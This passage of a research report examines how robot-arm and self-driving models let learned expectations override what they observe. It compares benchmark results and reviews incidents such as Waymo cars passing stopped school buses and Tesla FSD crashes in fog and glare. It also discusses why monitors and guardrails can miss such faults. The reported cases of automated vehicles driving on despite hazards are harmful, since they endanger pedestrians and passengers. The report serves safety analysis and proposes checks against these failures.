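Training a model to rely more on the instruction can weaken the scene shortcut and strengthen the instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by running π0.5, APT and RSS on three LIBERO-PRO suites. The table shows how often each model reached the requested object and completed the task.

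| Model | Built on | New request: reached | New request: completed | Object moved: reached | Object moved: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Its own release | 44.6% | 29.6% | 62.6% | 31.7% |
| APT | Qwen3-VL-2B | 50.1% | 30.9% | 54.9% | 18.8% |
| RSS | π0.5 | 58.8% | 37.1% | 78.7% | 46.1% |

APT followed new requests a little more often than π0.5 but reached moved objects less often, which looks like a trade-off between the two shortcuts. But APT also has a different VLM, action expert and pretraining data, any of which could have caused the difference. Isolating the effect of two-stage training would require testing APT's model without it. Zhang and colleagues also tested the version with a frozen VLM, whereas Xu and colleagues got better overall results on LIBERO-PRO with the version that trains the VLM as well.

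How far APT trails π0.5 on moved objects also depends on the test. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Goal suite and left their old places empty, APT reached 79 of 180 (43.9%) and π0.5 reached 86 (47.8%). APT reached more than π0.5 at distances of 20 to 30 centimetres and fewer beyond that. The gap was wider in LIBERO-PRO's version of the suite, where objects swap places. APT reached 64.0% of the moved objects in that test, and π0.5 reached 75.8%.

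RSS is a better comparison because its developers started from π0.5. On average, it did better than π0.5 on both kinds of change, so a gain in one does not require a loss in the other. But on moved objects, it did worse in the Goal suite (66.8%, compared with 75.8% for π0.5) and better in the Object suite (78.8%, compared with 22.0%).

The retraining probably accounts for most of the improvement on moved objects, because CAG, which is nearly the same as the run-time half of RSS, gave the released π0.5 no such improvement at the same strength. It is less clear why learning many wordings would help an arm find a moved object. Varied wording may make it harder for the model to associate an instruction with one fixed place, but nobody has tested this. RSS's developers also fine-tuned π0.5 themselves, and their version may differ from the official one in ways unrelated to the wordings.

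Xu and colleagues describe a sharper trade-off for LangForce. In their LIBERO-PRO comparison, LangForce averaged 21% on new tasks, compared with 1% for π0.5, but only 7% with moved objects, compared with 21% for π0.5. They suggest that LangForce ties the action so closely to the instruction that it suppresses the visual cues needed when the layout changes.

The gain on new tasks in that comparison is probably an artefact. π0.5's near-zero scores seem to come from the LIBERO-PRO coding error, which gave the model the original instruction instead of the new one. With the error fixed, π0.5 averages 26% on new tasks in Chen and colleagues' results, higher than LangForce's 21%. LangForce must have received the new instructions, because it could hardly have scored 48% on new Spatial tasks without them.

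LangForce may not have caused the low score with moved objects either. GR00T-N1.7, whose action expert has a related design, averaged 20% on new tasks and 1% with moved objects without any such training. LangForce's baseline might show the same pattern, but Xu and colleagues did not test it. CAG was tested on π0.5 with no other changes to the model, so it provides better evidence than any of these retrained models that reducing one shortcut can strengthen another.

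ECT shows a milder version of the problem, in which removing one redundancy leaves another. To remove both shortcuts, the demonstrations have to vary the position of each object and the request made in each scene, independently of each other. If the butter were on the left whenever someone asked for it and on the right whenever someone asked for the juice, its position would vary, but a model could still predict it from the instruction alone.

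### Whether varied data would be enough

Chen and colleagues' experiment with the real UR5e arm gives the clearest case for varied data. A policy trained in a single layout succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials at new positions. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaches, succeeded in 30 of 40. Training on pairs raised the figure to 35 of 40, while success in the familiar layout fell from 40 of 40 to 37 of 40, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

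If the four layouts were equally common, a policy that recalled one place per instruction could fit at most a quarter of the demonstrations. The trained policy could still have memorised all four layouts separately, but its success at new positions suggests that it learned to find the object. Moving the objects between recordings adds some work for the operator, but far less than recording several times as many demonstrations.

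Models can also learn things from larger and broader datasets that they cannot learn from a few layouts. When Xu and colleagues trained only on the task data, without large-scale pretraining, their two-stage method retained some of its benefit but did much worse with new objects and surroundings. The π0.7 paper likewise reports that more diverse data improve instruction following.

But training data can be varied and still lack the kind of variety a model needs. In another real-robot experiment, Lian and colleagues trained LangForce on 254,786 episodes from 20 robot datasets, then fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations with green, blue and yellow blocks, often with several colours in view so that the robot had to use the instruction. It picked up a single block of a familiar colour in 25 of 30 trials but a red block in only 9 of 30, compared with 7 for π0.5 and 2 for LangForce's baseline. The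 arm could lift blocks, and words for colours are among the most common in robot data, but neither broad pretraining nor ambiguous scenes made the skill transfer reliably to one new colour.

Guo and colleagues' RoboFollow data have a similar weakness, because they vary the requests but not the position paired with each one. Despite its broad pretraining, π0.5 had the instruction shortcut after fine-tuning on LIBERO. Adapting a broadly trained model with uniform demonstrations can therefore bring the shortcut back.

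Models may not make full use of suitable variety even when their training data contain it. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row, already contains demonstrations where the same instruction requires different motions in different scenes. After ordinary training on these data, π0.5 completed all five instructions in 57.6% of test sequences. When Chen and colleagues arranged the same data in pairs, the rate rose to 75.6%. Training with additional altered scenes but no pairing gave 65.7%.

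Each of these CALVIN figures comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, an 18-point gain with no new demonstrations suggests that how training presents the data matters, as well as how varied the data are. Pairing would also be an easy first step for anyone with a large existing dataset, because it involves finding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different motions.

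## Evidence from robots and vehicles in use

No public investigation has traced a crash or traffic violation to a learned prior that overrode a clear observation. Regulators have documented cases in which a car kept driving despite something its sensors could detect. They don't know the cause in most of these cases, and in the rest it was something other than a learned prior. The cars on the road also differ from the research models tested so far, so the failure rates in those tests don't apply to them directly.

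### What the vehicles run

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a VLM in its driverless cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that processes sensor data in two ways. An encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) for fast reactions. A VLM trained with Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane past the fire is clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

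Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and judge space too poorly on their own, so Waymo uses its VLM only to supply hints. A language prior could make a hint wrong, but the lidar and radar data would still reach the decoder by a separate route.

Waymo's system still has some ingredients of the shortcuts. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "ADV history" among the model's inputs, which probably means the car's own past motion. Waymo also calls its detailed maps a "prior". These maps are inputs rather than expectations from training, but they can be out of date, just as a remembered location can. However, Waymo supplements imitation with simulated driving, in which the model is penalised for bad outcomes. This should weaken an ego-history shortcut, because a car that keeps its past speed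 and hits a stopped lorry loses reward.

Alpamayo's tests are more closely linked to a product. Electrek reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first production car with NVIDIA's whole driving system, including Alpamayo's reasoning. A human driver has to supervise the system. NVIDIA says an end-to-end AI stack does the driving while a "classical" safety stack runs in parallel. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, the full system also has a policy and safety evaluator, while Alpamayo 1 is a release for researchers. Alpamayo-1.5's simulated collisions therefore show what a planner of this kind can do without the other parts, but they don't measure how often a CLA would fail to brake. NVIDIA also offers a robotaxi platform that combines the classical stack with cameras,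 radar and lidar.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone to detect and respond to the road ahead. FSD has no lidar or radar to fall back on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says that Tesla and Wayve describe their systems in much the same way as Waymo describes its VLM-based research. That similarity does not establish that FSD is a VLA.

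A driver supervises FSD in an ordinary Tesla, but not in the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026 (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

Much less is public about robot arms. Other companies can use Physical Intelligence's latest models through its hosted service, but the service doesn't reveal which companies do or what protective equipment surrounds the robots. The documented incidents below all involve cars.

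### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Waymo explained why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. In the first known case, the car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then proceeded. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

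The cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the buses, so a better camera would not have helped. The flashing lights had some influence on what the cars did, but a rule against blocking traffic outweighed them. A strong prior overrides an observation in the same way, except that here engineers designed the rule rather than the model learning it from demonstrations. The wrong prediction could have come from a learned expectation, such as that a bus beside a waiting car is about to pull out, but Waymo's phrase "changes to the method for predicting" intentions could also mean many other things.

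The case also shows how fast a fault like this can spread. Waymo reported that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the same software. It had updated them all by November 17, 2025.

Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. In November 2026, the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

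The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of one of the later incidents. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

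According to the record of the question, the software flagged its uncertainty and a human assistant resolved it wrongly by answering "No". The video alone could suggest instead that the car had registered the bus and ignored it. It is still unclear why the assistant gave that answer, and why it could outweigh stop arms that the car's cameras could have shown. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

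### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has identified nine crashes in which FSD was in use and airborne matter or lighting impaired the view. One person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not recognise that camera performance had deteriorated, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In Tesla's responses, the agency found additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis.

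These crashes resemble an override in that the car kept driving as though the road were clear. But the observation was poor, and a poor image should leave the prior nearly unchanged. The fault lies in how the car acted when it was uncertain. When fog could be hiding a stopped vehicle, even a small chance of one can justify slowing down. A system that doesn't detect the fog has no reason to slow down, because it treats an image without a visible vehicle as evidence of an empty road.

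The crashes are therefore better evidence of failed perception and a failed monitor than of a strong prior. A prior might have contributed where FSD lost track of a vehicle it had detected earlier, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

### Reports without a known cause

Other incidents superficially fit the pattern. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall after Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. It had no final fix and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

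A car that enters a closed lane may have relied on an outdated map or on how open roads usually look. It may also have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and misjudged which lane they closed.

The basic facts of a crash can be hard to establish. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three cases in federal filings and discuss how much information is redacted from the public records. A system can also be engaged without the software controlling the car's motion. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that investigators confirmed the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD.

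### What a replay could show

Video and speed records alone can't show whether a failure was an override in the strict sense, because they would look the same whether the car never detected a stopped lorry or detected it and kept its speed.

The best method is to rerun the car's own software on its recorded inputs. Investigators would need the exact software version and everything the model received, including all sensor data, the ego history, the map and messages from remote staff. For a model that uses flow matching, they would also need the starting noise, or enough repeated runs to see how much the plan varies. They could then change one input at a time and see how the plan changes.

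| Test on the recorded scene | Result expected if a prior overrode the observation | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard and keep everything else | The plan hardly changes | A large change means the hazard did influence the car |
| Read the detected objects or the internal activations | The hazard is there, in the right place and correctly marked as moving or stationary | If it is missing, perception failed |
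| Put in a hazard the model usually avoids, at the same distance | The car brakes | If it doesn't, it may have been unable to stop |
| Keep the hazard and change the suspected source, such as the past speed | The car avoids the hazard | If not, some other input or rule may be responsible |

The last row needs care because a false past speed can conflict with the images, which can disturb the model by itself. The version of the model also matters. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller ones to imitate them, and runs only the smaller ones in the car. A replay on a teacher could therefore miss a behavior that only the smaller model has.

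NHTSA already demands much of the necessary data. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it told Tesla to supply each crashed car's event data, internal network logs and video, along with renderings of the system's planned path and the road users around it. A planned path that runs through a vehicle on the object list would be strong evidence that detection had not failed. In the same letter, NHTSA also requires Tesla to assess whether one particular update would have improved detection and the system's response. This is a counterfactual about the software, and NHTSA doesn't ask Tesla to rerun the same software on an altered scene.

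Waymo's simulator can change the weather, time of day, traffic lights and other road users in a recorded drive. Engineers could use it to remove only a school bus's stop arm from a recording, then compare the vehicle's plans with and without the arm.

### Why ordinary safeguards can miss it

A robot arm that reaches for where the butter used to be moves smoothly and stays within its limits, and a car that keeps its speed towards a stopped lorry is driving normally until the last few seconds. Neither produces the jerky motion or error message that would alert an operator.

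A strong prior can also override observations without any sign of uncertainty in the model's output. One way to measure uncertainty is to sample several plans and check whether they disagree, but a strong prior can lead them all to the same mistake, as it did when all six of Alpamayo-1.5's sampled plans ran into the same obstacle. Checking for unfamiliar input works for a black camera image, but it can miss a table with the butter in a new place, which looks almost exactly like the tables in the training data. Reasoning traces are also an unreliable warning, since the action may not depend on them.

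This leaves the person in charge, who may not know that anything is wrong. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

Overall safety figures can also hide the problem. Waymo reports a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth of that for human drivers. The school bus violations are consistent with this figure, because a fault confined to one uncommon situation hardly changes an average over more than a hundred million miles, especially if it has caused no collisions so far.

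### Checks outside the model

Speed and force limits work regardless of the model's estimate of the scene. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm moving half as fast hits with a quarter of the energy. These limits reduce the harm from a wrong motion but don't correct it. They also don't account for what the arm is holding, and a gentle push with a knife can still injure someone.

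An independent collision check can prevent the accident itself. It needs a measured distance to whatever is in the path and the distance the car needs to stop:

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the braking rate. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 11 metres to stop. The check doesn't have to override the planner until an obstacle is that close, so it will seldom brake without cause. At 30 metres per second, the stopping distance is 84 metres. The check must therefore detect from much farther away whether something is really in the lane, and if it mistakes a sign or a bridge for an obstacle, the car brakes hard on a motorway.

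A check like this would suit the stopped lead car in Cercola and colleagues' tests, where the obstacle was solid and directly ahead. It would not have kept Waymo's cars behind the school buses, because nothing was blocking the lane. Lidar has the same limitation, since it measures the position of the bus but not the meaning of its flashing lights. A lidar reading used only as an input to the driving model can also, like any other input, have too little influence, as happened with TransFuser++ on the blocked road.

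Waymo goes further with a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer's usefulness depends heavily on how independent it is of the system that generates the paths. In its 2025 description, Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same decoder that generates the path. If the layer also takes its list of objects from that decoder, neither would account for a pedestrian missing from the list. Waymo described this layer in December 2025, a month before the Austin car passed the bus, so the layer either did not cover that situation, accepted the assistant's answer, or failed in some other way.

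Waymo argues for such layers partly for commercial reasons, since its rivals hope to do without them. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that single end-to-end systems add risk because even the best models still hallucinate.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most general version of the argument in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They distinguish safe motion (no collisions or excessive force) from safe decisions (such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove), and add a third category for behaviour that people can predict and trust. Motion filters can't detect a dangerous decision, and a language model that judges decisions is too slow to prevent a collision. They therefore propose two gates that the robot's model can't bypass.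 A decision gate screens each plan and can reject it or ask the user, and an action gate adjusts or blocks the motor commands.

The main alternative is to train the robot's model to be safe. Kim and colleagues object that catastrophes are rare in training data and that, when a trained model fails, nothing checks its commands before they reach the motors. This is a good argument for a final check outside the model, but weaker support for their title's claim that one is "necessary", because they illustrate the design with examples and do not test it. A model could also become so reliable that the gates' false alarms would do more harm than the gates prevent, although the results with moved objects and stopped cars suggest that current VLAs are far from that.

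They acknowledge the problem of false alarms. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects and children would make the robot freeze while holding the pan. In the design they prefer, the gates share information, so the robot keeps a metre away from the child instead of the usual 30 centimetres and puts the pan down farther away.

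The gates would help less with the failures that recur in the robot tests. When π0.5 reaches for the butter's old place, the plan ("pick up the butter") is right, so it passes the decision gate. The motion is smooth and hits nothing, so it passes the action gate too. Catching the error takes a more specific check that compares the hand's target with the butter's position as measured by a separate object detector. Kim and colleagues' monitoring layer could include such a check, which would take fairly little compute. Its value would depend on how well the detector recognizes the object.

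The detector would also need to make different mistakes from the robot's model. Kim and colleagues want guardrails to share no parameters or training objectives with the model they monitor, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard when the guardrail is a large pretrained model too, since such models often learn from overlapping data.

### What regulators and standards ask for

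US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks afterwards. NHTSA is auditing the data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, particularly how far Tesla relied on its judgment that some federal standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. Settling which equipment rules apply will not show whether the car brakes for a stopped vehicle.

Investigations examine driving behaviour more directly. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the maximum distance at which FSD detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for counts of correct and false alarms from the software that detects poor visibility. It also asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced unnecessary braking, since a system tuned to ignore doubtful hazards will ignore some real ones. The distances and alarm counts would show what the system detects, but not whether a car detects a hazard and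 drives on.

UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, includes a relevant scenario. On a test track, the car must avoid a stationary vehicle in its lane at speeds up to the system's maximum. The car approaches at a steady speed, which recorded driving rarely combines with a stopped vehicle ahead, so a planner that mostly copied its past speed should fail. The regulation doesn't require a matched run without the obstacle, so a car could pass by slowing down in response to the track's appearance, although this is less likely if the tests also include ordinary driving in the same place.

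ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a model's prior overriding camera input. Manufacturers are expected to search for situations that trigger these hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the choice of tests is largely theirs. For robots, Kim and colleagues classify the established industrial standards as motion-level protection. These standards rely on engineers being able to specify dangerous states in advance, and those states do not usually include a robot hand closing gently on the wrong object.

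None of these rules requires a counterfactual scene test. Adding one to a track test would mostly mean repeating the approach without the obstacle and comparing the two speed records. For a robot arm, the equivalent would be the tests with moved and swapped objects.
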